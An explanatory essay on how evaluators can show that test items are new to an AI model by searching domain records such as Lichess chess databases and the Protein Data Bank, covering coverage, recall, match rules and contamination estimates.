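# Showing that a test item is new to an AI model by searching records of its domain

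## What it takes to show that a test item is new

A good score on a test can mean that an AI model worked out the answers, or that it had already seen the test items in its training data and repeated what it had stored. An evaluator who could search that data might be able to tell which, but the developers of most leading models keep it secret. In a few fields, the evaluator can instead search a collection of almost everything the field has produced, such as chess games, molecular structures, source code, mathematical papers or patents. If the test item isn't there, the evaluator argues that the model probably never saw it either. That argument is sound in some cases and worthless in others, and the empty search result alone doesn't show which.

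An evaluator gives a chess position to a model whose training data is secret. White, to move, has a king on f1, a queen on f7, bishops on a2 and a3, and six pawns. Black's king is on d7, hemmed in by its own pieces. White can mate in two moves. The bishop on a2 goes to e6 with check, the king must go to d8, and the queen mates on f8. The model finds the mate, and the evaluator wants to know whether it could have remembered the solution.

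An evaluator can search for a chess position in the Lichess Masters database, which holds more than 2.7 million games played since 1952 by players rated 2,200 or higher, roughly master strength. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) used the database as a stand-in for the hidden training data of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Suppose the evaluator searches it and does not find the position.

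Failing to find the position in the Masters database would be weak evidence that it is new to a model, because it is puzzle 00sHx in a file of 6,057,356 puzzles that Lichess, a free chess site, offers for download with solutions. Researchers have trained chess models on that file more than once. The evaluator searched the wrong records, since the puzzle comes from an online game on Lichess and the Masters database holds games that strong players played in person.

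A *test item* is one question, position, problem or task that an evaluator gives to a model. *Training data* is everything the developer trained the model on, including machine-generated data and the data used in later fine-tuning (further training on smaller, chosen sets of examples). *Contamination* means that the training data contains a test item, its answer or a close copy of either. A *record* is a searchable collection intended to hold everything of one kind. According to Lichess, for example, its open database contains every rated game played on the site, which by June 2026 came to 7,949,495,674 games of standard chess. An *empty search* is a search of the record that returns no match.

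### From an empty search to an absent item

An empty search is strong evidence that a test item is new only if three premises hold. The record must contain the items of this kind that are in the training data, the search must find matching items that are in the record, and the matching rule must treat two items as the same when they are alike in the ways that matter.

*Coverage* is the share of the training data's items of a given kind that the record also holds. Missing items that the developer used are a problem, but extra items that the developer never used do little harm, even if there are billions of them. In a rare disclosure, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) reports that the chess games in the pretraining data of OpenAI's GPT-4 (the data for the long first stage of training) came only from players rated 1,800 or higher. A game between two players rated 1,900 could therefore have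 been in the training data but would be missing from the Masters database, which starts at 2,200. The full Lichess record may close much of that gap, but it leaves others, such as the 3 million games between computer programs in the training set for *ChessGPT* (2023), an early chess language model.

*Recall* is the share of matching entries in the record that the search finds. It can drop to zero, as it does with puzzle 00sHx. The Lichess file lists this puzzle's position one move before the one the solver sees, with Black's king still on e8, followed by the king's move to d7 and then the solution. An evaluator who pastes the solver's position into a text search of the file gets no result, though the puzzle is there. Playing out the first stored move of every puzzle before comparing fixes this. Other failures are outside the evaluator's control. The Lichess database kept growing, but a notice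 from Lichess (2026) warned users that its advanced search was missing recent games because the site had reached the maximum number of games it could index.

The *match rule* determines when two items count as the same. Chess programs usually write a position as a line of text that lists the pieces, whose turn it is, a few special rights such as castling, and two counters, one of them the move number. A rule that compares whole lines will treat the same position as different if it arose at move 18 in one game and move 20 in another. Dropping the counters easily fixes this. A harder case arises if White's pawn in the mate in two is on h3 instead of h2. Any exact rule counts this as a different position, but the mate is unaffected, and a model that had stored the original puzzle would have little trouble with the new one. An entry that fails the match rule but is similar enough to help the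 model is a *near match*. A looser rule will catch some near matches, but it will also flag positions that would not have helped the model.

The same difficulty arises with any text item. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that a developer can delete every exact copy of a test question and still leave paraphrases, fragments of solutions, discussions and synthetic data that lead to the answer.

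### Four things "new" can mean

An evaluator who calls an item new may be making any of four claims:

- the exact item is absent from the training data;
- its answer is absent;
- no near match is present;
- the item is unlike the training data in general.

Evidence for one of these often gets passed off as evidence for another, so it is worth seeing how they come apart.

A model's training data can contain a test item without its answer. The test items in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) are 68 conjectures, drawn from problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised, all of which were open in August 2026. A public website lists the problems, so a model's training data may well include them, but it cannot include a complete solution because the literature contained none. Adamczewski and Bloom caution that a solution to an open problem can still be a fresh arrangement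 of known techniques, and that experts may need time to judge how much of it is new.

Conversely, a model may already have read the answer to a question that nobody has leaked. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) describes a private test in clinical genomics with questions written from published case reports. None of the questions has leaked, but the reports are on the web, and a model that has read them can supply the associations they document without reasoning from the evidence. A similar problem arises when a test asks a model to predict from older evidence which gene causes a disease. If researchers identified the gene before the model's developer finished collecting training data, the question tests only memory.

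Ruling out the exact item does not rule out near matches. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, trained a small chess model on 13,341,057 puzzle positions from the Lichess file, after removing every position that also appeared in the test. This guaranteed that the exact test positions were absent from training, which no one can guarantee for a commercial model. But the test puzzles came from the same file, so probably few of them lacked a near match among the training positions. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) calls such a match a semantic duplicate, meaning a training example that is worded differently from the test item but has the same core, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. In the paper's experiments, training on duplicates of half a test sometimes raised scores on the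 other half too, which suggests that duplicates can also help with items they don't match.

An item with no near match can still be typical. Angulo and colleagues give the example of newly written word problems that follow a familiar template. Models that do well on such problems often make mistakes when someone changes the names or numbers. The chess positions of Pleiss and colleagues show the same distinction. For one group, they played ten random legal moves for each side from the starting position, which produced positions that still look like the early part of a game. For another, they placed the two kings and up to ten more pieces per side on random squares, which produced positions unlikely to occur in a game between people. They discarded any position that appeared in the database, so no remaining position in either group had a match there, but only the second group's construction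 gives a reason to think its positions are unlike the training data in general.

What an evaluator needs to show depends on the test. To rule out memorisation, in the narrow sense that the model repeated a stored answer to this item, the evaluator has to show that the answer is absent from the training data. In chess, it is usually enough to show that the exact position is absent, because a stored best move is attached to its position. In genomics this is not enough, for the reason just given. A test of generalisation measures whether a model can handle problems beyond the ones it learned from, so the evaluator has to show at least that near matches are absent too. A conclusion about unfamiliar problems in general requires items that are unlike the training data as a whole, but such items may be harder for reasons other than novelty. A search for exact matches that finds nothing directly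 supports only the claim that the exact item is absent.

Even if all four claims hold, a model could still look up the answer while taking the test. Angulo and colleagues treat this as a separate kind of contamination, one that is specific to a particular run. Evaluators can guard against it by cutting off network access and reading the transcript.

### The probability that remains

An empty search lowers the probability that the item was in training. How far depends on two numbers. One is the prior probability *p*, the evaluator's estimate before searching. The other is the *miss rate* *m*, the probability that a method reports no match for an item that was in the training data. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the item was in training after an empty search is

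pm / (pm + 1 − p)

For a search of a record, an item from the training data turns up only if the record holds it and the search then finds it, so

m = 1 − coverage × recall

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 items and thinks half of them were in training. If the record has a coverage of 0.9 and the search has a recall of 0.95, the miss rate is 1 − (0.9 × 0.95), or 0.145. The search will find no match for about 72 of the 500 items that were in training. It will also find no match for the 500 that were not. About 13% of the roughly 572 items without a match were in training.

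| Prior *p* | Coverage | Recall | Miss rate *m* | Probability after an empty search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.145 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.715 | 42% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.145 | 57% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.145 | 2% |

Even with a perfect search tool, the miss rate is at least the share of the training data that the record lacks, so the second row improves little on the first. Low coverage makes the search nearly useless. For the mate in two, an evaluator who knew about the puzzle file might put *p* at 0.9 and guess that the Masters database covers a tenth of such positions. With a recall of 0.95, a search that found nothing would then lower the probability only from 90% to 89%.

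The prior can be almost enough on its own to show that an item is new. Chess has about 10 to the 43rd power legal positions, and Pleiss and colleagues call the chance that a particular random, crowded position was in training negligible. They are surely right, even without the evidence from the database. People can reasonably disagree about *p*, so it is good practice to report the miss rate separately and let readers use their own prior.

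The formula assumes that there are no false matches, meaning that a search for any item the model did not train on finds nothing. If a share *f* of those items do match something in the record, 1 − p becomes (1 − p)(1 − f) and the result goes up a little. With *f* at 0.2, the 13% in the first row becomes 15%. Coverage and recall should also be the figures for items like the one in question, since an average over all chess games may be far too high for puzzles. Recall is fairly easy to estimate by searching for entries known to be in the record, but coverage is harder because the training data is secret. The formula also does not account for the match rule. Even if the chance that the exact position was in training is 13%, it may be almost certain that a near match was.

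### Dates, and methods that use no record

Sometimes an evaluator can argue from dates instead. A model's *cutoff date* is the date after which the developer added nothing to its training data. An item created after that date cannot have been in the training data, so *p* in the formula is zero before any search begins.

A date after the model's cutoff can show that an item is new only if the cutoff is correct and covers fine-tuning as well as the main training run. The item must also be as recent as it looks. Lichess users played 86,483,328 rated games of standard chess in June 2026, all of them too recent for a model with a cutoff at the end of May. But players often repeat the same openings, so the position after move five of a June game may be a century old. Searching the record up to the cutoff date is a sensible way to check for such repeats. A sound date establishes that the exact item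 is absent from the training data, but the answer could still be there if someone published it, or the material it rests on, before the cutoff. Even an item written last week can have a near match from ten years ago.

Two other methods do not use the record. One is an *n-gram* search, which checks the training text for runs of *n* consecutive words, tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes) or characters that also occur in the test item. It requires access to the training text and easily misses a reworded copy.

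*Membership inference* uses a model's outputs, or the probabilities it assigns to words, to estimate whether an item was in its training data. It does not require access to that data, but Angulo and colleagues warn that probing a closed model from outside cannot verify that an item was absent from the data, and that the truthful entry for such a model is often "unknown".

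## Chess positions looked up in game databases

Chess has the easiest records to search of the five fields. A position fits on one line of text, a computer can compare two positions exactly, and free chess programs can grade almost any answer. Pleiss and colleagues used these advantages to study how much language models depend on having seen a position before, using the Masters database to estimate which positions were familiar.

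### Three sets of 500 positions

The set of common openings came from a search that began at the starting position, kept every position that had occurred in at least 1,000 of the database's games, and dropped a line of play as soon as it fell below that number. The other two sets held positions absent from the database, one generated by random play and the other by placing pieces at random.

Each model received a position as text and had to name one move, without using tools. Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any person, then supplied the *centipawn loss*, the damage the move did in hundredths of a pawn. If *b* is the engine's evaluation before the move and *a* its evaluation afterwards, both from the mover's side, then

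loss = min(max(0, b − a), 1000)

The best move has a loss of 0, and a move with a loss well above 100 is a blunder. An illegal move counts as a loss of the full 1,000, the same as getting checkmated.

| Model | Illegal moves: openings | Illegal moves: random play | Illegal moves: random placement | Average loss: openings | Average loss: random play | Average loss: random placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
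| GPT-3.5 | 62.8% | 82.4% | 95.8% | 648 | 893 | 989 |
| GPT-4o | 14.4% | 28.0% | 67.6% | 175 | 514 | 849 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% | 56 | 441 | 838 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0% | 0% | 12.4% | 9 | 70 | 287 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% | 14 | 207 | 729 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% | 35 | 434 | 830 |

(Each model had to write its move in two notations. The GPT rows use the one that gives the start and target squares, and the other rows use standard chess notation. The GPT results follow the same pattern in both.)

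Every model did worse as the positions became less familiar. On random placements, the GPT models with little or no reasoning played no better than a program that picks legal moves at random, even when Pleiss and colleagues counted only their legal moves. The newest model in the study, Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026, also ran with its extended reasoning switched off.

When GPT-5 reasoned for longer, its average loss fell by 77% on common openings, 85% on random play and 65% on random placements. Pleiss and colleagues nevertheless conclude that reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation, because the improvement per 1,000 tokens was 22.5% on openings and only 3.8% on random placements. This argument is weak because GPT-5 used about 3,400 tokens on an average opening and about 17,000 on an average random placement, and anyone who thinks longer about harder problems will improve less per minute.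 Better recall is also an odd explanation for the largest relative gain, which came on the random-play positions, because none of them is in the database.

The study's conclusion can tolerate some of the random placements having been in the training data. Their presence would probably have helped the models, so the true gap between familiar and unfamiliar positions would be even wider than the measured one. But an evaluator who wants to credit a model with *solving* new positions needs the empty search to be strong evidence that they are new, because undetected contamination would inflate the model's score.

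### What absence from the Masters database is worth

Pleiss and colleagues checked the database with 50 simulated games, in which Stockfish repeatedly played one of its three best moves. They counted a position as covered if the Masters database contained it or it had at most seven pieces, because endgame tables list every such position. Nearly all the early positions were covered. The share covered then fell quickly, was lowest around move 30, when about 20 pieces were left, and began to rise again around move 49 as fewer pieces remained.

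This shows how soon a plausible game reaches a position that isn't in the database, but not how much of the training data the database covers. The open Lichess record has nearly 8 billion games, almost 3,000 times as many as the database, and grows by roughly 100 million a month.

In *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, Walker and Lyons (2026) measured the overlap between two collections of games. They trained small networks on about 10 million Lichess games from March 2025 and tested them on 10,000 games from April. Only five of the test games were complete duplicates of training games, but 157,565 of the 699,713 test positions (22.52%) had also occurred in training, so a game's later date does not show that its positions are new.

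If a developer had trained a model on the April games and an evaluator had searched the March games, coverage would be about 0.225 by the same figure, so even a perfect search would have a miss rate of 77%. The Masters database probably covers ordinary online chess even less well, because it has about a quarter as many games as the March collection and its players are stronger.

### Searching 8 billion games

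The obvious remedy is to search the full Lichess record. Its compressed files take up more than 2 terabytes and would expand to over 15, which is awkward but no longer prohibitive. *Aix*, a free extension for the database program DuckDB, stores the games more compactly and runs queries on them in SQL, the standard database language. A sample query that counts every square a king moved to in December 2025 takes 92 seconds on a desktop computer with 24 processor threads. The full record is about 80 times the size of a recent month, so a similar query on all of it should take around two hours.

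Searching for positions takes more work, because the files store moves and the computer has to replay each game to recover the positions. Walker and Lyons's training games averaged 68 positions each, which suggests that the Lichess record contains about 540 billion, counting repeats. Test items rarely number more than a few thousand, so the evaluator can put them in a lookup table, replay the games one by one, and check each position against the table. This covers every item in one pass, without an index of all the positions. For jobs too complicated for SQL, the developer of Aix provides a separate code library that decodes the games.

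When the developer announced Aix, many months were still missing from the ready-made files. Anyone can convert those months from the original downloads, but an evaluator who forgets to will get an empty result that looks the same as one from a complete search. Evaluators can catch this mistake by adding a few positions from every month to the test items and checking that the search finds them.

### Deciding when two positions are the same

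Before comparing test items with recorded positions, the evaluator has to put both into one standard form. In FEN, the usual notation, a difference in either move counter, the en passant square or the castling rights can make one position look like two.

Dropping the *counters* is safe except in rare endgames where the 50-move drawing rule matters. Walker and Lyons left them out when they measured overlap, and Lichess leaves them out of its file of analysed positions.

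*En passant* is a pawn capture that is legal only immediately after the opposing pawn has advanced two squares. Some programs record the square the pawn passed over after every such advance, and others record it only if a capture is possible. After White opens by moving the king's pawn two squares, one program may write "e3" where another writes a dash, though the positions are identical. The evaluator should blank the *en passant* field unless there is a legal *en passant* capture.

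*Castling rights* are harder to handle because they can change the answer. A position in which the king has already moved and returned is a different problem if the best move is to castle, but effectively the same problem if castling is irrelevant. A sensible compromise is to search once with the castling rights and once without, and to report any extra matches from the looser search as near matches.

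*Transpositions* are different move orders that lead to the same position. A search that compares move sequences misses positions repeated this way. In Walker and Lyons's data, 157,565 test positions from human games also occurred in training, but only 120,604 had arisen there by the same moves, so a sequence search would have found 77% of them. For their random games, where players reach the same position by unusual move orders, it would have found 52%.

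Finally, an evaluator can *mirror* a position without changing the problem, by swapping the colours of all the pieces, flipping the board from top to bottom and giving the move to the other side. In the mirrored version of the mate in two from puzzle 00sHx, Black's bishop goes from a7 to e3 with check, White's king moves from d2 to d1, and Black's queen mates on f1. If neither side can castle, as here, the evaluator can also reflect the board from left to right, which makes four equivalent versions. The simplest approach is to generate all four, keep whichever comes first alphabetically, and do the same for every recorded position. It is less clear how much a stored answer to one version helps a model with another, because the two lines of text look very different.

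### Positions too improbable to be in any record

A complete search with perfect matching still covers only the record. For randomly generated positions there's a better argument, which requires no search.

Suppose a generator never produces any particular position with a probability above *q*. Let a record contain *N* different positions, all fixed before the generator runs. The probability that the new position is in the record is the sum of the probabilities of producing each recorded position. There are *N* terms in that sum and none exceeds *q*, so

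probability of a match ≤ N × q

The evaluator needs to know only roughly how many positions the record contains, not which ones. *N* can therefore be the number of positions in the secret training data itself, which removes the problem of coverage.

To work out *q* for random placement, assume that the generator has already chosen the pieces and the side to move, and that every arrangement of those pieces on the 64 squares is equally likely. With eleven pieces a side (a king, a queen, a rook, two bishops, two knights and four pawns) there are

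64! / (42! × (4! × 2! × 2!)²) ≈ 9.8 × 10³³

arrangements. The factor 42! accounts for the empty squares, and the other factorials for identical pieces trading places. Many of these arrangements break the rules, for instance by putting a pawn on the last rank. Assume, pessimistically, that only one in 1,000 survives the generator's checks. The survivors remain equally likely, so *q* is about 10⁻³¹.

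The table compares this with two sparser boards. One has a king, rook, bishop, knight and two pawns on each side, and the other has seven pieces that are all different. The first value of *N* is 540 billion, for the Lichess games. The second is 10¹⁵, for an imaginary training set of a quadrillion tokens in which every token is a chess move that produces a new position.

| Pieces on the board | Arrangements | *q* | *Nq* for the Lichess games | *Nq* for 10¹⁵ positions |
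|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 9.8 × 10³³ | 1.0 × 10⁻³¹ | 5.5 × 10⁻²⁰ | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 12 | 3.9 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0025 |
| 7 | 3.1 × 10¹² | 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | above 1 (no use) | above 1 (no use) |

Counting the four mirror images as one position raises these figures by at most a factor of four. With 22 pieces, the chance that even one of 500 positions is in the imaginary training set is below one in a trillion, so for crowded boards the database search by Pleiss and colleagues added no evidence that the positions were new. But their generator skips a piece if a side already has the maximum number of that type, so some boards have fewer pieces than others. The bound applies separately to each set of pieces, so the evaluator should count the pieces on each board before relying on it.

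Positions reached by random *play* are more likely to recur than the number of possible games suggests, because many move orders lead to the same position. With about 25 legal moves at each turn, there are roughly 10²⁸ ways to play ten moves a side. If each side makes ten moves that don't interfere with one another, it can make them in 10! orders, which gives 10! × 10!, or about 1.3 × 10¹³, routes to one position. The probability of that position is then about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵, and *Nq* for the Lichess games is about 0.0008. With 21 legal moves a turn, *Nq* is closer to 0.03. Neither figure is a strict upper bound, because other sets of moves can sometimes reach the same position. For the imaginary training set, *Nq* exceeds 1, so the bound is useless.

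Positions from random play may not be new, because random games start from the same position as human games, and the positions they are most likely to reach are also the ones people are most likely to have reached. On average, Walker and Lyons's random games repeated the opening moves of some training game for only three half-moves (a half-move is one move by one side). After twenty half-moves, most positions are probably new. An evaluator can test this by generating, say, 10,000 positions and searching the Lichess record for all of them. If none turns up, the generator's true match rate is below about 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. That result applies only to the record searched, whereas the bound for random placement also covers the training data.

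The bound also assumes that the record doesn't depend on the generated positions, which stops being true once someone publishes them. Pleiss and colleagues have put their data online, so a developer could since have trained a model on it. A careful evaluator would generate a fresh set for each new model. Like any exact match rule, the bound doesn't exclude near matches, since pieces scattered at random can still form an ordinary fork or a back-rank mate.

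### What game records leave out

The bound doesn't help with positions from real or realistic games, so the evaluator still has to search for them. Even the full Lichess record has several gaps.

Endgame tablebases give the correct result for every position with up to seven pieces, and most of those positions have never occurred in a recorded game. A language model may well not have trained on tablebases, but an evaluator can't treat a six-piece ending as new just because it appears in no recorded game.

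A position that is missing from game databases may still appear in published analysis. The Lichess file of analysed positions had 394,669,566 entries in July 2026. They come from the site's analysis board, where users can explore moves that nobody played. A match in this file is also more worrying than a match in a game, because the file supplies the answer by listing Stockfish's preferred line, while a game only records what a player did, which may have been a mistake.

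Chess engines also play enormous numbers of games against themselves. A search of human games would not find these, but some are used to train language models. Harini, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Collaboration Between a Language and a Non-Language Agent*, connected a language model to the engine Leela Chess Zero. For the first stage of training, they used positions from the engine's self-play, paired with the moves it chose.

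Developers can also produce their own chess data. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025), Hwang, Lee and colleagues turned Lichess puzzles into prompts that included the legal moves, and trained versions of the language models Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 on the answers the models generated. The positions in that study at least came from a public file. According to Lichess' *End of Year Update 2025*, Google DeepMind has used the site's puzzles to train an AI that composes new ones. If a developer trained a language model on AI-composed puzzles and kept them private, no public record would contain the positions or the solutions.

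### Telling novelty from difficulty

Positions that an evaluator has shown to be new may also be harder. If they are, a model's low score on them is only weak evidence that it struggles with positions because they are new.

The random placements of Pleiss and colleagues differ from normal chess in many ways, as they acknowledge. Their generator rejected positions in which the side that had just moved was in check, but not those in which the side to move was. The player to move was therefore in check in 54% of the random placements, compared with 0.4% of the common openings. A player in check has few legal moves, so a model that overlooks the check will usually make an illegal one. Positions with check accounted for 57% to 97% of the illegal moves on random placements, depending on the model. Among positions without check, the gap in illegal moves was smaller but remained. For example, GPT-4o's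 rate of illegal moves rose from 32.7% on random play to 51.7% on random placements.

The 1,024-token limit that Pleiss and colleagues set on Claude's answers was a separate handicap. Claude reached the limit on 200 of the 500 random placements, one random-play position and no openings. In those answers, it had begun to reason in prose instead of returning the short answer that the prompt required. Excluding the truncated answers lowers its illegal-move rate on random placements from 72.0% to 54.3%, but the positions that led to truncated answers are probably not typical.

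Pleiss and colleagues trust the illegal moves more than the centipawn losses. They argue that because the rules are the same in every position, a player who knows them should be slower on a strange board but no less accurate. They did not test human players on their positions, but they cite an experiment by Eyal Reingold and Heather Sheridan in which novices and experts spotted double checks with error rates below 1%, even when unfamiliar letters replaced the usual piece symbols. Spotting a double check is much easier than finding a legal move on a crowded, chaotic board, so I think the experiment is only mild support.

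Studies of models with known training data can separate the two explanations more clearly. Walker and Lyons's networks received the moves of a game and had to reproduce the exact position after each one, including the counters. The largest networks got 99.95% to 99.99% of positions in human games right, and 99.93% to 99.98% of the positions that had never occurred in training, so whether the exact position was new made practically no difference for this task.

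The same networks scored only 61% to 81% on random games, but most of the drop came from the games' length rather than their novelty. The random games averaged 329 positions, against 70 for the human games. When Walker and Lyons cut the random games to the lengths of the human ones, accuracy rose to between 96.6% and 99.0%, though a small gap remained. One network went from 61.2% to 98.7%, and many of its errors in the long games had involved the move counters.

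Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, went further and removed a whole class of positions from the training data. They started with about 528 million positions from Lichess games, each labelled with Stockfish's best move, and deleted the roughly 2.5 million in which a side had more pieces of some type than it starts with, such as three queens, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. Such positions can arise only after a pawn reaches the last rank and becomes another piece. They trained a network with 270 million parameters on the rest, so its training data certainly contained no such position.

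The network still chose a legal move in 99.6% of puzzles from the deleted class and matched Stockfish's first choice in 67.7%, compared with 100% and 70.5% for ordinary puzzles. On bizarre boards with two to four white rooks and up to 15 white knights, 90.2% of its moves were legal but only 2% matched Stockfish's first choice. So new positions don't inevitably lead to illegal moves, at least for a network trained on half a billion chess positions. Pleiss and colleagues tested general-purpose language models, so this doesn't refute their result, but it suggests that the result depends on how much chess a model has learned as well as on whether the position is new.

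Move quality also depends on how many good moves a position offers. When the back-rank pieces were shuffled at the start of the game, the network's move matched Stockfish's first choice only 23% of the time but was among Stockfish's top ten 85% to 89% of the time. Several opening moves are usually about equally good, so a mismatch with Stockfish's first choice is little evidence of a bad move. *Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers*, the 2026 version of the study, puts more emphasis on the limits of the network's strategy.

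### Fresh puzzles and changed rules

Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) generates new test items. Each of its 100 puzzles comes from a game that began with six random moves by each side and continued with Stockfish playing at a randomly chosen strength. Epoch then used full-strength Stockfish to find positions with a single best move that the weaker version had missed. Epoch removed puzzles with obvious captures and got about one usable position from every five games.

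The six random moves alone wouldn't guarantee novelty, because the same rough calculation as for random play would put *Nq* for the Lichess games above 1. The engine's later moves make a repeat far less likely, but their randomness is hard to quantify. Epoch has published the benchmark's code and many of the models' solutions, so it is more certain that the puzzles were new to models trained before December 2025 than that they are new to later ones.

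When Epoch released the puzzles that month, no leading model solved as many as 40%. In October 2026 it re-ran every model it could on a second version and got broadly similar scores. The new version also addressed a fault in the first, where some Claude models had often used up their token budgets without submitting a move. For Epoch's human baseline, five players each tried 20 of the puzzles. The best two, rated 2,400 and 2,035, solved 75%, and a player rated 2,265 solved half. The sample was somewhat harder than the full set, but puzzles that strong players fail this often are plainly difficult as well as new.

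Another approach keeps the familiar position and changes the correct answer. In atomic chess, a capture also blows up the pieces on neighbouring squares, so a move that wins a piece in ordinary chess may destroy the player's own king. In *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess*, Co and Konuganti collected 200 positions in which the best ordinary move is a severe blunder under atomic rules. Half came from ordinary games and half from atomic ones. Any of these positions may have been in a model's training data, but a model that repeats the best ordinary move will give a wrong answer.

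In the same positions, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 gave away 2.1 to 4.6 times as much of their winning chances under atomic rules as under ordinary rules. More reasoning narrowed the gap but did not close it. In some transcripts, the model correctly worked out that a move would fail under atomic rules but played it anyway.

Atomic chess might simply be harder for the models, whatever they remember. *Atomic Chess as a Counterfactual Benchmark for Quantifying Rule-Conditioned Generalization*, by Co and Konuganti, partly answers this objection. The effect was hidden when they compared positions without selecting for a conflict between the two sets of rules, and general difficulty should have shown up there too. But the selection may itself make the test harder. Co and Konuganti describe the degree of conflict as an adjustable level of hardness, and a lapse does more damage in positions chosen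 because a natural move is disastrous. The models may also have seen atomic games, since Lichess offers 28.5 million of them for download. That would probably have helped them under atomic rules, so it can't easily explain why they did worse.

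## Protein and crystal structures compared with structure databases

Most developers of models that predict protein structures train them largely on one public archive, the Protein Data Bank (PDB), and state the cutoff date they used. Every entry in the archive has a release date, so an evaluator can reconstruct nearly all the experimental structures such a model learned from and compare a test structure with each of them. An evaluator who searches a chess database, by contrast, has to guess how much of a model's training data the database covers.

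A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Many drugs are small molecules that bind to a hollow in the protein, called a pocket. Chemists call the small molecule a *ligand* and its position and shape in the pocket its *pose*. A *co-folding model* takes the protein's sequence and the ligand's chemical formula and predicts the structure of the two together. The best known is AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind and its drug-discovery spin-off Isomorphic Labs released in 2024.

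In *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) tested AlphaFold 3 and three similar models, Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-1, all with a training cutoff of 30 September 2021. Their test set, Runs N' Poses, which they first described in a 2025 preprint, contains 2,600 protein–ligand structures that the PDB released between the cutoff and 9 January 2025. They kept only good-quality X-ray structures, and only one from each group of closely related proteins with the same ligands.

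### A score in place of yes or no

A search of the training data for these exact structures would find nothing because of their dates. Škrinjar and colleagues instead measured how similar each one was to the closest training structure.

For each test structure, they first used Foldseek, a program that compares protein shapes, to find PDB entries whose proteins could be aligned with the test protein. They then calculated the *pocket coverage*, which is the share of the amino acids around the test ligand that line up with amino acids around the training ligand. ("Around" means within 6 ångströms, where an ångström, or Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre.) Next they laid one ligand over the other and calculated a score called SuCOS, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the two overlap in volume and in the placement of their chemical features. The similarity is the product of the two:

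similarity = pocket coverage (in %) × SuCOS

The closest training structure is the one with the highest product of pocket coverage and SuCOS, so a high score requires both a similar pocket and a similar ligand pose. If a training structure's pocket covers 80% of the test pocket and the ligands have a SuCOS of 0.5, the similarity is 40. A nearly identical ligand pose with a SuCOS of 0.9 scores only 18 if the pocket coverage is 20%.

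Earlier tests mostly used yes-or-no rules. One common rule treats a protein as new if no training protein shares more than 40% of its sequence. This rule misses near matches because proteins from one family can share less than 40% of their sequence and still have the same fold, pocket and way of binding a ligand. The validation of AlphaFold 3 also used a threshold for chemical similarity between ligands, but this misses chemically dissimilar ligands that bind in almost the same pose.

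The product compares a test structure with only one training structure at a time, so a model could have learned the pocket from one entry and the pose from another even if neither entry scores high. It also doesn't account for how often the ligand occurs elsewhere. Some molecules, such as the cofactors that many enzymes need, appear in the PDB in hundreds of unrelated pockets. When Škrinjar and colleagues removed ligands with 100 or more close chemical analogs in the training data, most of the successes on low-similarity structures disappeared.

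### Late structures that resemble early ones

The benchmark's page on the public platform Polaris, *Runs N' Poses*, gives the number of test structures at each level of similarity after those common ligands are removed.

| Similarity to closest training structure | Test structures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 76 | 3.7% |
| 20–30 | 106 | 5.1% |
| 30–40 | 149 | 7.2% |
| 40–50 | 272 | 13.1% |
| 50–60 | 301 | 14.5% |
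| 60–70 | 364 | 17.6% |
| 70–80 | 328 | 15.8% |
| 80–100 | 477 | 23.0% |

All of these structures postdate the cutoff, yet about 71% score above 50 and fewer than 4% score below 20. In the full set, 75% of the ligands score above 50. PoseBusters, an older benchmark that developers often quote, is worse, with 87% of its structures above 50.

Laboratories keep returning to the same proteins. When a protein matters for a disease, chemists make dozens of variations on a promising molecule and determine the structure of each one bound in the protein's pocket. The largest cluster of similar structures in Runs N' Poses contains 171 structures of a single enzyme, the main protease of the virus that causes Covid-19, and the second largest contains 136 protein kinases with various inhibitors. An evaluator who relied on release dates alone would mostly test whether a model can handle the next molecule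 in a familiar series. That ability is useful in drug development, but the test would give little evidence of how well the model handles new pockets or new kinds of ligand.

As the PDB grows, structures unlike anything in it also become rarer. Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1, has a training cutoff of 1 June 2023, which added more than 25,000 PDB entries to its training data. Only 1,028 of the 2,600 test structures are later than that cutoff, and a larger proportion of them have close relatives in the training data. At a given level of similarity, Boltz-2 did no better than Boltz-1.

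### Success rates and what copying would achieve

Škrinjar and colleagues counted a prediction as a success if it passed two tests. The predicted ligand's atoms had to lie within 2 Å of their true positions on average (measured as root mean square deviation), and the distances between ligand atoms and protein atoms had to score above 0.8 out of 1 for accuracy. The second test catches predictions that place the ligand correctly but model the pocket around it wrongly.

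For all four models, the success rate fell as similarity fell. The trade article *Co-Folding Models* describes the decline as nearly linear, down to about 20% for the most novel poses. The pattern held when the team kept only one structure from each cluster and when they varied the size of the pocket.

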